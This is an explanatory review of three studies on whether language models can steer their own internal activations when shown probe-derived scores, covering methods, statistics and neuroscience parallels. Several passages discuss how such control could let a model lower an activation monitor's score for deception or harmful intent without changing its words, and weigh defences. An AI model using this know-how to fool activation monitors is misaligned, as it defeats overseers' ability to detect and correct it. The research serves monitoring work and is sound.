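# Can language models control their own internal activations when they see only a score?

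## What activations, probes and scores are, and what control would mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Researchers can use these to identify properties of a sentence, such as whether its tone is positive or whether it states something true. More recently, they have asked whether a model can change its activations on request. One way to test this is based on neurofeedback, a neuroscience procedure in which a person sees a signal computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. Since 2025, three research groups have adapted this procedure to language models. They compute a number from a model's activations, put it into the conversation as text, and ask the model to change it.

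Three papers reach different conclusions. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models can control some of their activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) replied that a model could get the same results by inferring from the visible text, and found no reliable control once this was prevented. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) found slight control in three of ten models. Much of the disagreement is about what the score measures and how a model could change it.

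### From text to activations

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI). The vector starts out encoding only the token's identity and its position in the text. It then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta), and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

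Each layer makes two additions. With normalisation left out, Ji-An and colleagues write them, for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$, as

$$h_i' = h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{a} \mathrm{ATTN}^{(a)}\big(h_i^{(l-1)};\ \{h_j^{(l-1)}\}_{j \le i}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = h_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i').$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads. A head at position $i$ gives a weight to every position up to and including $i$, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the vector at $i$. The second comes from a small network, the MLP, which uses only the vector at position $i$. So a token can affect another token's activations only through attention, and only if it comes earlier in the text. For example, the word "fine" has the same token embedding in "a fine meal" and "a fine of forty pounds". The activations at "fine" can differ between the two phrases only if the text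 before it differs, because later words cannot affect them. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

### From activations to a score

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Most probes in this literature are linear, meaning that training finds a direction in the $d$-dimensional space along which, for example, positive and negative sentences separate. Aoki and colleagues had each model repeat text from 100 labelled sentences for 50 turns while it received random scores, and recorded the average activation at every turn. They fitted a logistic regression to 80 of the sentences and tested it on the other 20. Accuracy averaged 73.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

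Turning a sentence into a number then takes four steps. The first averages the activations over the sentence's tokens, which gives a single vector $\bar h$. The second projects $\bar h$ onto the probe's direction $w$, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products, and adds a constant $b$ to get $z$. The third converts $z$ into a probability with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The fourth multiplies $p$ by 100 and rounds down.

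Take a toy model whose activations have three entries instead of thousands, and a sentence of three tokens:

$$h_1 = (1, 0, 2), \quad h_2 = (0, 1, 1), \quad h_3 = (2, 2, 0), \qquad \bar h = (1, 1, 1).$$

If the sentiment probe has $w = (0.8, -0.5, 0.1)$ and $b = 0$, a sentence with average activation $(1, 1, 1)$ has a projection of $0.8 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4$. The probability of "positive" is then 0.599, and the score is 59. If the same sentence has an average activation of $(1.5, 1, 1)$ in a different conversation, the projection rises to 0.8 and the score to 68.

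If the average had moved to $(1.5, 1.8, 1)$, which is a larger change, the projection would be $1.2 - 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.4$ and the score would still be 59. The probe measures only movement along its own direction, so a model's activations can change a lot at right angles to that direction without affecting the score. The logistic function also flattens towards its ends. A projection of 4 gives a score of 98, and adding the same 0.4 that took the sentence from 59 to 68 leaves it at 98. A sentence that already scores near 0 or 100 is therefore a poor test. For sentiment, Aoki and colleagues used neutral sentences, and Baldelli and colleagues picked sentences that scored near the middle, in both cases so that the score had room to move in both directions.

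A readout is any fixed function that takes a model's activations on a sentence and returns one number. The score is that number in the form the model sees. The three studies compute it differently. Ji-An and colleagues mostly split the projection at its median and show the model only a label, 1 or 0. Aoki and colleagues use the probability recipe above. For most of their readouts, Baldelli and colleagues subtract a typical activation from each token's activation, take the cosine of the angle between the result and a direction, and average over tokens. The vector's length does not affect the cosine. The team then rescales the result so that a reference set of sentences has its median at 50 and its 1st and 99th percentiles 100 points apart, without capping scores at either end. A point on this scale is not equivalent to a point of probe probability, so comparing raw points between the Baldelli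 and Aoki studies would mislead.

A readout also does not have to mean anything. Of the 42 that Baldelli and colleagues use, six come from probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. The rest include directions that the researchers drew at random, keeping those that were hard to predict from simple facts about the words. They did this because anyone who works out that a readout is sentiment can raise it by writing something cheerful. Control depends on whether the model can move the number the probe returns, so it does not matter much here whether the probe is a good measure of sentiment.

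### What a frozen model can change

In all three studies, the model's weights stay frozen. These are the parameters learned in training, and they determine what each layer computes. With the weights fixed, the model's activations depend only on its context, so the same tokens in the same order give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between runs. The model can therefore learn during the experiment only from the conversation itself, which researchers call in-context learning.

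If the sentence that produces the score is the same on every turn, only the earlier conversation can make its activations differ from one turn to the next. Aoki and colleagues keep the sentence fixed by instructing the model to reply with it on every turn. Baldelli and colleagues instead write the reply for the model, a step called prefilling, so the model processes words it did not choose.

In the toy model's first turn, the sentence scores 59, and the next message reads "Score: 59". In the second turn, the same sentence appears again. Its tokens' starting vectors still contain no information about the score, but at every layer the attention heads at those tokens can now add information from the instruction, the first copy of the sentence and the digits of the score. If this changes the average activation to $(1.1, 1, 1)$, the projection is 0.48 and the score is 61.

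One rise isn't enough to show that the model controlled its activations. The conversation has grown longer, which alone can shift activations, and any digits in the score message would also have had some effect, since the model attends to whatever text is in its context. The model has control only if its activations respond to the scores in the instructed direction, rising when it is told to maximise and falling when it is told to minimise. Researchers need comparison sessions to establish this, just as human studies need sham feedback, in which a subject sees someone else's signal.

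The equations above show that the words of a sentence do not completely determine a model's activations, because attention lets the score influence the activations on that sentence. Only experiments can show whether a trained model uses this route to control them. Aoki and colleagues consider the objection that fixing the words leaves nothing to control. They reply that if the words did determine the activations completely, that would itself answer the question, since models could not control their activations independently of the text. They also point out that people learn to change their brain activity while looking at an unchanging picture.

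### The procedure in people

The experiments on language models most closely copy decoded neurofeedback, a technique used with human subjects. A scanner records activity in a brain region, a previously trained classifier (the decoder) converts the pattern into one number, and that number sets the size of a circle on a screen. The experimenter asks the subject to make the circle as large as possible without explaining what it stands for.

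In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues showed ten subjects striped patches at three orientations and trained a decoder to identify the orientation from activity in the early visual cortex. They then randomly chose one orientation as each subject's target. Over the next five or ten days, the subjects lay in the scanner with no patch in view and were told to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain". Six seconds after each attempt, a green disc appeared, and its size represented the decoder's estimate of how likely the activity pattern was to be the target orientation. Subjects earned a larger cash bonus if their discs were larger on average.

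The estimate was at about chance for the first thirty trials and rose above chance before the end of the first day. Afterwards no subject could say anything close to what the disc had measured, and when the experimenters asked them to pick their target from the three orientations, they did no better than chance. Yet they had become better at recognising the target orientation in a noisy image, and subjects whose brains had produced the target pattern more during training tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.87). The decoder computed a weighted sum of activity over small volumes of brain tissue, which is mathematically the same operation as the projection in the toy example. Its positive and negative weights nearly balanced, so raising the activity of the whole region would not have enlarged the disc.

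Unlike in the model experiments, the subjects in the study had no stimulus in front of them while they tried. *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity* (Koizumi, Amano and colleagues, 2016) included one. Its 17 participants had learned to fear a red and a green grating through mild electric shocks. In three daily sessions, they then looked at a grey grating, the same on every trial, and tried to enlarge a disc for money, using any mental strategy. The disc grew with the decoder's estimate of how likely it was that the visual cortex was representing the target, which was one of the two coloured gratings. That estimate averaged 50.2% on the first day, which is chance, then 58.9% on the second and 57.2% on the third. The participants did not discover the rule, and afterwards their skin response to the target colour was lower than their response to the other one.

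These shifts are modest, about nine points above chance on the second day and seven on the third. But each participant's estimate varied widely from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 45 points. Koizumi and colleagues consider this variation critical because it let participants experience the whole range of pairings between brain pattern and reward.

The parts of the model experiment correspond almost one to one with those of the brain experiment. The fixed sentence replaces the grey grating, activations replace brain activity, the probe replaces the decoder, and a number in the chat replaces the disc.

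### Control of single neurons

People and animals can exert finer control than this. According to the review *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers*, Fetz showed in 1969 that monkeys could be conditioned to control the firing of individual neurons in the motor cortex, and Fetz and Baker (1973) later had a monkey control two neurons differentially. In *Operant conditioning of single units in rat motor cortex allows graded control* (Ego-Stengel, Arduin and colleagues, 2013), the firing rate of one neuron in a rat's motor cortex drove a water bottle towards the animal. Most of the trained neurons fired more, and the effect grew from session to session. A follow-up, *Bidirectional control of a one-dimensional robotic actuator by operant conditioning* (Arduin, Frégnac and colleagues, 2014), conditioned single neurons to fire both faster and slower, aiming to hold the bottle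 at the rat's mouth.

For people, the usual reference is Patel and colleagues (2021), *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*. Ji-An and colleagues cite it together with the 1973 monkey work as evidence of single-neuron precision, in which the subject changes one neuron's activity independently of the activity around it. The review *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* describes another experiment, in which twelve patients with electrodes in the brain saw two half-visible images laid over each other and had to bring one out fully. The firing of four neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a memory area, set the mix. These patients knew their goal and could simply concentrate on the target image, which made their task easier than controlling a disc of unknown meaning. A model's task is similarly easier once it has worked out that the score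 follows sentiment.

Ji-An and colleagues give a reason to doubt how far these results apply to language models. Neurofeedback experiments typically run for hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons. The equivalent in a model would be a weight update, which the model experiments rule out, so a model has to achieve within one conversation what a rat's brain achieves partly by rewiring. They suggest using drugs that block lasting synaptic change to test how much of the biological skill survives without it. The animal and human results show that feedback can teach a brain very precise control, but until someone runs that test, it remains unclear whether a network that cannot rewire should be able to match it.

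### Three ways a score can move

Suppose now that researchers tell a model to raise its score, and the score goes up. Baldelli and colleagues distinguish three explanations.

(i) The model may have followed a surface strategy, choosing its text from the pattern of sentences and scores in the conversation. If a sentence about a funeral scored 31 and one about a birthday scored 74, a sentence about a wedding is a sensible next try. The model needs no access to its activations to make this choice, since anyone reading the transcript could make it too.

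(ii) The model may have used its own activations to choose its text. Perhaps something in its internal state as it begins a sentence tracks the readout, and it favours certain continuations for that reason, although nothing in the transcript links such sentences to high scores. The words still change the score, but the model chooses them using what philosophers call privileged access, which here means access to internal facts that an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot recover.

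(iii) The model may have changed how it processes the sentence. Anyone could have written the words, but the activations on them shift in the instructed direction.

Baldelli and colleagues count only (ii) and (iii) as control, because only these require the model to act on its own activations. The explanations also predict that a score can change under different conditions, so experiments can test them.

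| How the score moves | What the model changes | Still possible if another model writes the sentences? | Still possible if the sentence is fixed? | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Surface strategy | Its choice of words | Yes | No | No |
| (ii) Choice of words through access to its activations | Its choice of words | No | No | Yes |
| (iii) Changed processing | Its activations on given words | Yes | Yes | Yes |

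The definition is deliberately undemanding. It does not require a model to represent its own state or be able to describe it, and Baldelli and colleagues do not ask whether a model that passes has introspected. The human results give some support for separating control from introspection, since the subjects of Shibata and colleagues learned to produce a pattern they could not identify afterwards. The definition also counts the abilities in (ii) and (iii) equally, though a model with only (ii) can lower a score by changing what it says, while a model with (iii) could lower it without doing so.

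That difference matters because researchers now train probes to monitor models for deception and harmful intent, expecting activations to be harder to disguise than text. If a model could lower such a probe's score on a deceptive sentence without changing its words, the probe could miss the deception it was trained to detect.

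## The view that models can control their activations

The main evidence for this view comes from a study that Ji-An and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. (Some later papers cite it as "Li et al." because the proceedings list the first author as Ji-An Li.) The researchers showed each model a series of sentences, each with a label that depended on the model's own activations, and then asked the model to imitate one of the labels. The activations moved as instructed along some directions. They also moved, but much less, when the researchers, not the model, chose the words.

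### The labelled examples

Ji-An and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama 3 with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and of Qwen 2.5 with about 1, 3 and 7 billion. They chose chat versions partly to study activations in the assistant role, which matters most once people use a model. The sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. The team used 600 of its scenarios to find directions in activation space and another 600 for the control experiments.

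To label a sentence, they projected its average activation $\bar h$ at one layer onto a direction $w$ and compared the result with the median $\theta$ for that direction:

$$a = w^\top \bar h, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a > \theta \\ 0 & \text{if } a < \theta. \end{cases}$$

For example, if four sentences have projections of −0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.25 and the labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Splitting at the median gives equal numbers of zeros and ones for any direction. The team also tried labels with eight levels and got similar results.

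At each layer, one target was the morality direction, which a logistic regression had learned for separating moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512, which were computed without the moral labels. The first component (PC 1) is the direction along which activations vary most from sentence to sentence, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. Most components have little or no overlap with the morality direction, so they have no clear meaning. Comparing these targets shows whether a direction is easier to control when it has a clear meaning, and whether it is easier when activations vary a lot along it.

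The prompt first tells the model that each sentence will have a score of 0 or 1 for "the activation of your brain", and that it should try to work out how the score is calculated. Each example consists of the user message "Say something", an assistant reply containing a sentence from the dataset, and the sentence's label. The user message is neutral because a request to say something immoral would reveal the target. After up to 256 examples, a final message tells the model to imitate label 0 or label 1 without copying an example.

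The team repeated this at five layers spread from the first to the last, with nine different numbers of examples and eight target directions. They ran each of the 360 combinations 100 times with randomly sampled sentences.

### Writing a sentence and processing a given one

In the explicit control task, the model writes the final sentence itself. Suppose the sentences with label 0 mostly describe cheating and theft. A model told to imitate label 0 might write about lying to a friend. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so the words themselves can produce the target activations. A positive result could therefore come from a surface strategy of writing about a similar topic.

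In the implicit control task, the researchers prefill the final sentence with one drawn at random from the dataset, so it may not suit the instruction. For example, a model told to imitate the sentences about cheating may be given one about helping a stranger. If the activations on the same sentence differ between the two instructions, the model must have processed it differently.

The digits in the instruction are a possible confound. A model might react to "imitate label 1" differently from "imitate label 0" whatever the examples contain, for instance because it associates 1 with "yes" or "good". Ji-An and colleagues dealt with this by swapping the labels of two groups of sentences, A and B:

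| Label of group A | Label of group B | Instruction | Group to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Imitate 0 | A |
| 0 | 1 | Imitate 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | Imitate 0 | B |
| 1 | 0 | Imitate 1 | A |

Suppose the digit 1 in the instruction adds 0.3 to the projection by itself, and imitating group B adds 0.2. The first two rows alone would give a difference of 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from the digit. Over all four rows, the projection averages 0.35 when the model imitates B (0.5 and 0.2) and 0.15 when it imitates A (0 and 0.3). The difference is 0.2, the true effect of the examples. The digit's effect cancels because each group is paired once with each digit.

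So the effect depends on which sentences had which label. But the swap can't show how the model uses that information, and Aoki and colleagues object that the model could simply infer the target from the text.

### Which directions moved

The study measures control with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average projections under the two instructions, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

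$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{imitate 1}} - \bar a_{\text{imitate 0}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

A positive $d$ means that the activations moved as instructed. If both sets of projections follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 1 means that a random sentence from the "imitate 1" runs has a higher projection than a random one from the "imitate 0" runs 76% of the time. With a $d$ of 0.2, this happens only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 100 runs per instruction, the 95% confidence interval around a $d$ of zero extends about 0.28 in each direction, so testing a single combination of layer, target and number of examples can't reliably reveal a very small effect.

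In explicit control, activations shifted most along the morality direction, and more along early principal components than late ones. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, prompts for PC 2 had a significantly larger effect than prompts for PC 512. How easily a direction can be controlled seems to depend on its meaning as well as its variance, since the morality direction was easier to control than PC 1, along which activations vary most.

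The effects generally grew as the number of examples rose towards 256. Some growth is expected, because without examples the instruction to imitate label 1 doesn't refer to anything. In the revised paper, Ji-An and colleagues report replicating their results on three more datasets, covering true and false statements, happy and sad emotions, and sycophancy (favouring a user's beliefs over the truth).

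Implicit control followed broadly the same pattern, but the effects were much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. Ji-An and colleagues take this to confirm that the words a model writes account for a substantial part of explicit control, and conclude that some control remains without them.

How $d$ is calculated affects what "much smaller" means. In implicit control, the final sentences are a random mixture of moral and immoral ones, so their projections already differ widely, and $d$ divides the shift by this spread. A shift that occurs on every sentence can therefore give a small $d$ if it is small compared with the ordinary differences between sentences. Comparing each sentence with itself under the two instructions would be a more sensitive test of whether any control exists. For a monitor that has to tell moral from immoral sentences, though, $d$ is the more useful measure, because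 a shift must be large relative to that spread to put many sentences on the wrong side of the threshold.

Effects along the morality direction generally increased with depth and model size, and were stronger in Llama models than in Qwen models of similar size. The size trend is based on four Llama models and three Qwen models, and it may not hold for other tasks. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* later tested how well 25 open-weight models could strengthen a concept in their activations on command, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and oldest, did best.

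In explicit control, the 70-billion-parameter model sometimes went further than imitation required, pushing its activations along the morality direction to more extreme values than they reached without any control instruction. The prompt hadn't asked for extreme values, so Ji-An and colleagues expect a larger effect from one that does. But the model wrote these sentences itself, and it may have reached the extremes by writing unusually moral or immoral ones. The result therefore doesn't show that it could move its activations that far on a sentence someone else had chosen.

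### How precise the control is

A prompt that moves activations along its target may move them along many other directions too. To measure this, Ji-An and colleagues computed the effect of each prompt on every direction in the test. For directions other than the target they ignored the sign, since the labels don't specify which way those should move. They then defined control precision as the size of the effect on the target divided by the average size of the effect across the components:

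$$\text{precision}(g) = \frac{|d_g|}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} |d_k|}.$$

Here $g$ is the target component, $d_k$ is the prompt's effect on component $k$, and $K$ is the number of components in the average. If a prompt moves its target by 0.6 and the average component by 0.3, its precision is 2. If it moves them by 0.1 and 0.2, its precision is 0.5, which means it affects its target less than it affects the average component.

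The team used a precision of 1 as the cut-off. In explicit control, average precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. They therefore estimate that a model can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in its activations. They found the same range in the 70-billion-parameter model and in implicit control, where precision was lower.

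The estimate is rough, with a wide range, because the team tested no component between 32 and 128. A precision of 1 is also a low standard, since it only requires the target to move as much as the average component. The formula uses the absolute size of the target effect, so a prompt that moved its target the wrong way could still have high precision. Precision is therefore meaningful only when $d$ is positive.

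Each prompt has one target, so the experiments show how many components a model can move one at a time. They don't test whether it can control a 32-dimensional "space". To do that, a model would have to be able to move its activations in any combination of the 32 directions, for example up along PC 1 while holding PC 2 still.

The choice of data probably matters too. If the team fitted the components to one average vector per sentence, 600 sentences can yield at most 599 directions with any variation. PC 512 would then be near the end of the list and would capture small leftover differences between these particular sentences. A model could fail to control such a direction because the examples contain no stable pattern for it to learn, even if it could control other directions that the analysis did not single out.

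Ji-An and colleagues found that the prompts targeting an early component usually moved it most, but the prompts targeting a late component usually moved it less than prompts targeting something else. Asking the model to imitate labels for another direction would therefore often shift PC 512, a late component, more than asking it to imitate labels for PC 512 itself.

A plausible explanation is that labels for the morality direction or an early component give the model something recognisable to imitate. Imitating it changes the model's activations considerably, including along other directions. Labels for PC 512 probably look almost random, so imitating them changes little. If so, a late component moves mostly as a side effect of other changes, and its movement is not evidence that the model can control it. The published version of the paper acknowledges that the precision of control is limited.

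Ji-An and colleagues compare their low-dimensional space to what neuroscientists call the intrinsic manifold, the limited set of patterns in which neurons recorded together tend to vary. Subjects learn to control a feedback signal more easily when it depends on those patterns. The comparison fits the result that early components are easier to control, since they by definition capture the largest shared variation in the model's activations.

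### How the effect builds up across layers

In implicit control, the tokens of the final sentence have the same starting vectors under both instructions, so any difference between the two projections comes from what the layers add. If $\Delta_1^{(k)}$ and $\Delta_0^{(k)}$ are the average additions that layer $k$ makes to the sentence's tokens under "imitate 1" and "imitate 0", the difference at layer $l$ is

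$$w^\top \bar h_1^{(l)} - w^\top \bar h_0^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} w^\top\big(\Delta_1^{(k)} - \Delta_0^{(k)}\big).$$

This is one reason to expect weak implicit control in early layers, where attention has had few opportunities to bring in information from the instruction and the examples. Ji-An and colleagues similarly suggest that early layers may fail to process the instruction or act on it.

To see where the effect arises, the team took the morality direction of one target layer and projected the activations of all the other layers onto it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect rose gradually up to the target layer and then mostly levelled off, so many layers contribute to it.

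In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Ji-An and colleagues also reported a sharp drop at the last layer and suggested that components there were actively erasing the control signal. The drop could also occur because the last layer rearranges activations to predict the next token, without doing anything specific to control. In their revised account of the build-up, they leave out the suggestion of erasure and add that the pattern varies across datasets and models.

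### What the results can support

In the first version of the paper, Ji-An and colleagues claim that their method can target a particular internal state. They say they do not claim to have found metacognitive abilities beyond those in standard in-context learning. The method can target a state because researchers choose a direction first and compute the labels from it. In most studies of in-context learning, the labels come from outside the model, and researchers can't be sure which activations go with them.

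Their example is an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When the model added 36 and 59, it used several internal mechanisms, including one for sums near 92, but it didn't mention this one when asked how it had found the answer. If researchers had a direction for that mechanism, they could label sentences by how strongly the mechanism was active and test whether the model could control it.

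The revised version drops the disclaimer and makes a stronger argument. Ji-An and colleagues write that because the labels come from internal states, models can't rely on patterns memorised from training data and "must rely on mechanisms that can monitor corresponding internal states". They expect these mechanisms to overlap with the ones behind in-context learning.

A model may not have to monitor its own activations to learn labels that researchers computed from them, even though it can't have memorised those labels. The labels for the morality direction are correlated with whether a sentence is moral, and the model can notice this from up to 256 labelled sentences. Baldelli and colleagues later found that such pattern matching explains at least part of the control that models show when they write freely.

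The case for control therefore rests mainly on the implicit task, where the model can't choose the words. The strongest version of this case is that models from two families, given only labelled examples and an instruction, process someone else's sentence differently depending on which label they are told to imitate, and that the difference goes in the instructed direction even after the researchers cancel out the effect of the digits. A critic can accept this and still question the cause, for instance because the model may have started planning its own sentence before the prefilled one appeared.

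Another important difference from neurofeedback in people is that the model never receives a score for its own attempt. All the labels describe sentences from the dataset, and the model makes one attempt at the end. The subjects of Shibata and colleagues saw a disc after every attempt, so they could repeat what had worked. A human version of the Ji-An experiment would show people hundreds of pictures, each with a label for their brain's response to it, and then ask them once to produce the response that goes with one label. More examples improve a model's performance by making the target clearer. The experiment doesn't test whether a model could improve by receiving scores for its own attempts, and Ji-An and colleagues list multiple attempts among the extensions they leave for future work.

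A model could evade a monitor even without repeated attempts. Ji-An and colleagues treat the morality direction as a stand-in for a monitor that reads a model's activations. They expect real evasion to fall between explicit and implicit control, closer to explicit, because a model usually has many ways to phrase a reply. The model has less freedom to choose its words if someone also checks its text.

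A person could also use the prompts as an attack, since whoever writes them decides which labels the model sees. That person would need access to the model's activations to compute the labels. As defences, Ji-An and colleagues suggest training several monitors on different parts of the activation space, or training monitors only on directions that models can hardly control, such as the late components. The second defence may make monitors less effective, because late components capture little of the variation between sentences. The experiments did not test whether these components carry enough information about harmful content for a monitor to use.

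## The view that apparent control is inference from text

The models in the Ji-An study read up to 256 labeled sentences before they tried to control their activations. Aoki and colleagues argue that the models can infer the target from these examples. Once a model has worked out what the sentences with one label have in common, it can produce the right activations by writing another sentence of that kind, so its success doesn't show that it has any special access to its own activations.

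### Two conditions for privileged access

Aoki and colleagues illustrate privileged access with hunger. You know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you tell them. For language models, they define a stricter version. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if both of these conditions hold:

1. An external observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity.
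2. The model can access the quantity because its internal states encode it.

The idea comes from Song, Lederman and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a model was no better at reporting its own sampling temperature (a setting for how randomly it picks words) than another model that read the same text.

The second condition is harder to apply than the first. Activations can carry information that the rest of the network never uses, so a model may encode a quantity without being able to use it. To test whether it can, researchers can make sure that the text doesn't reveal the target and then see whether the model can still move towards it.

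### How a kind sentence can succeed

Suppose a model sees these four sentences, with labels that researchers computed from its activations along the morality direction:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| I drove my neighbour to the hospital at midnight. | 1 |
| I laughed at a boy who had fallen off his bike. | 0 |
| I gave my spare coat to a man who had none. | 1 |
| I kept the cash from a wallet I found. | 0 |

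The researchers then tell the model to imitate label 1, and it writes "I read to my grandmother every Sunday." The activations on this sentence will probably lie far along the morality direction, because its words are typical of the sentences about kind acts that the probe was trained on. But anyone who had read the four examples could have written the sentence without access to the model's activations.

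Aoki and colleagues call this surface strategy the trivial mechanism and contrast it with a metacognitive mechanism, in which the model uses privileged information about the probe's direction to manipulate its activations. Both mechanisms lead to a higher projection under "imitate 1" than under "imitate 0", so Ji-An and colleagues' result for freely written sentences can't distinguish them.

The labels come from a probe that makes mistakes, so a few kind sentences will get label 0 and a few cruel ones label 1. These sentences might help show whether a model is relying only on the text. A model that has simply inferred "label 1 means kind" should treat their labels as noise, whereas a model with access to its activations could learn from them. A prompt containing only such sentences would rule out the most obvious pattern in the text, though not others.

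### The planned sentence

With prefilling, the researchers write the sentence for the model, so it can't succeed by writing a kind sentence itself. Aoki and colleagues think this does not solve the problem, because the model may already have planned a sentence of its own.

When the same four examples are followed by the instruction to imitate label 1, the model may have begun to prepare a reply about something kind by the end of the instruction. The researchers then insert "I told my sister her painting was ugly." Because this sentence comes after the instruction, attention heads can read the activations from that preparation when the model processes the inserted words. Some of the preparation could carry over into the activations on those words and raise their projection on the morality direction. Under "imitate 0", the model would have prepared something cruel, and the projection on the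 same words would be lower.

This account of the effect is plausible, but Aoki and colleagues do not look for such a plan in the models' activations. Baldelli and colleagues similarly argue that the critique's results as a whole are consistent with pattern matching but do not directly prove that it produced the earlier findings. Measuring the shift token by token could help test whether it comes from an abandoned plan. If it does, the shift should probably be largest on the first few inserted words and fade as the sentence turns out to be about something else.

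The objection is a serious problem for anyone asking whether models have metacognition, the ability to monitor and control their own thinking, because the model has inferred the target from text that everyone can see. It matters less to someone who relies on a monitor that reads the model's activations. Even if the model was only planning a kind sentence, its activations on words it did not choose have moved in the instructed direction. This would mislead the monitor to the same extent, however the model identified that direction.

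### Directions without a clear meaning

Perhaps the earlier study's best evidence against this view is that models also moved their activations along principal components, most of which don't correspond to anything as recognisable as kindness. If label 1 means "above the median on PC 8", it is hard to think of a simple rule, like "write something kind", that a model could have inferred. Yet activations moved as instructed along early components, to some extent even on prefilled sentences.

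This reply works against a narrow version of the critique, in which a model needs a concept it could name, but it works less well against the general version. A direction unrelated to morality can still follow something visible in the text, such as sentence length, tense or topic. Early components are especially likely to do so because they capture the largest differences between the sentences. The model could continue the pattern without identifying it, and if it can write a sentence that fits, it can presumably plan one too.

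Models had much less success with the late components. The inference view predicts this, because there is little in the text to infer. But the same result would be expected if models had real control over only the few directions along which their activations vary most, so it doesn't favour either view.

Ji-An and colleagues would have needed an outside observer to show that the targets met the first condition for privileged access. The observer could have been another model that reads the same labelled sentences and tries to write one that fits. Baldelli and colleagues later ran such a comparison with numerical scores. Outside models moved a subject model's readouts about as far as a subject model of similar skill moved its own, even though the team had chosen most of the readouts to be hard to guess from the text. So a model may be able to learn to move activations along a direction through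 its choice of words, even if people can't describe that direction.

### A test with a hidden target

Aoki and colleagues therefore designed a test without labelled examples. Each session starts with a prompt describing "a score maximization game", in which the user will score each reply by their own criteria. The model's goal is to get the highest score it can, but it must reply only with one specified sentence. After each reply, a probe at one layer gives the probability $p$ that the sentence has label 1 (for example, that it is positive), and the next message shows the model a whole number from 0 to 100. The model then repeats the sentence and receives another score, for 50 turns in total.

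The number depends on one of three scoring rules. For a sentence with $p = 0.62$, they work as follows:

| Scoring rule | Score shown | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward label 1 | 62 | A higher $p$ |
| Reward label 0 | 38 | A lower $p$ |
| Random | Any whole number from 0 to 100 | Nothing the model does |

The instruction is the same under all three rules, so the model is not told which one applies. A model that can control the probe's output should still push $p$ up under the first rule and down under the second. Comparing these two rules also cancels out anything that affects both equally, such as the growing length of the conversation.

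An observer who reads such a session sees the same sentence 50 times and a list of numbers. Aoki and colleagues argue that this is not enough to work out what the probe measures. After each turn, they also ask the model whether the sentence is positive or negative. This question would reveal the target, so they leave it and the model's answer out of the conversation in later turns.

They ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with thinking mode switched off in the Qwen models. They used 256 fixed sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (positive and negative sentiment), 256 from ETHICS (acceptable and unacceptable actions) and 245 from True-False (true and false statements). In each model, they probed five depths, from the first layer to the last, and ran a separate session for every combination of sentence, depth and scoring rule.

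The probes did especially well in the middle layers. The models wrote the sentence themselves, on instruction, instead of having it prefilled, so they repeated it exactly in only 93.7% of replies. The occasional deviation may be worth accepting, because a model that intends to repeat a given sentence has no reason to plan a different one, and the objection about planned sentences therefore doesn't apply.

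Ji-An and colleagues had already reported control in two of the four models, both from the Llama family, so the choice of models alone is unlikely to explain the change of result. But the new task, besides hiding the target, also required the models to learn from numbers instead of two labels, and to find a strategy through trial and error instead of imitating examples. Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier task was easier in these respects too. If models do worse on the new task, it is hard to tell how much is due to privileged access and how much to the harder learning problem.

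### What the scores did

On the sentiment dataset, the probe's output at the middle layer rose over the 50 turns under all three rules. So when the researchers rewarded label 0, the score generally fell for a model told to maximise it. Without the comparison between rules, the sessions that rewarded label 1 would have looked like successful control.

The main statistical test compares the two rewarding rules at the final turn by subtracting the probe's output under "reward label 0" from its output under "reward label 1" for each fixed sentence. If the models have control, the average difference should be positive. The team also tested the models' reports about the state, by checking whether they more often described the sentence as positive, acceptable or true under "reward label 1". Three datasets, four models, five depths and these two measures gave 120 tests.

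After a correction for running so many, 45 of the 120 were significant in the predicted direction. They were very unevenly spread:

| Group of tests | Significant as predicted |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 24 of 40 |
| ETHICS | 13 of 40 |
| True-False | 8 of 40 |
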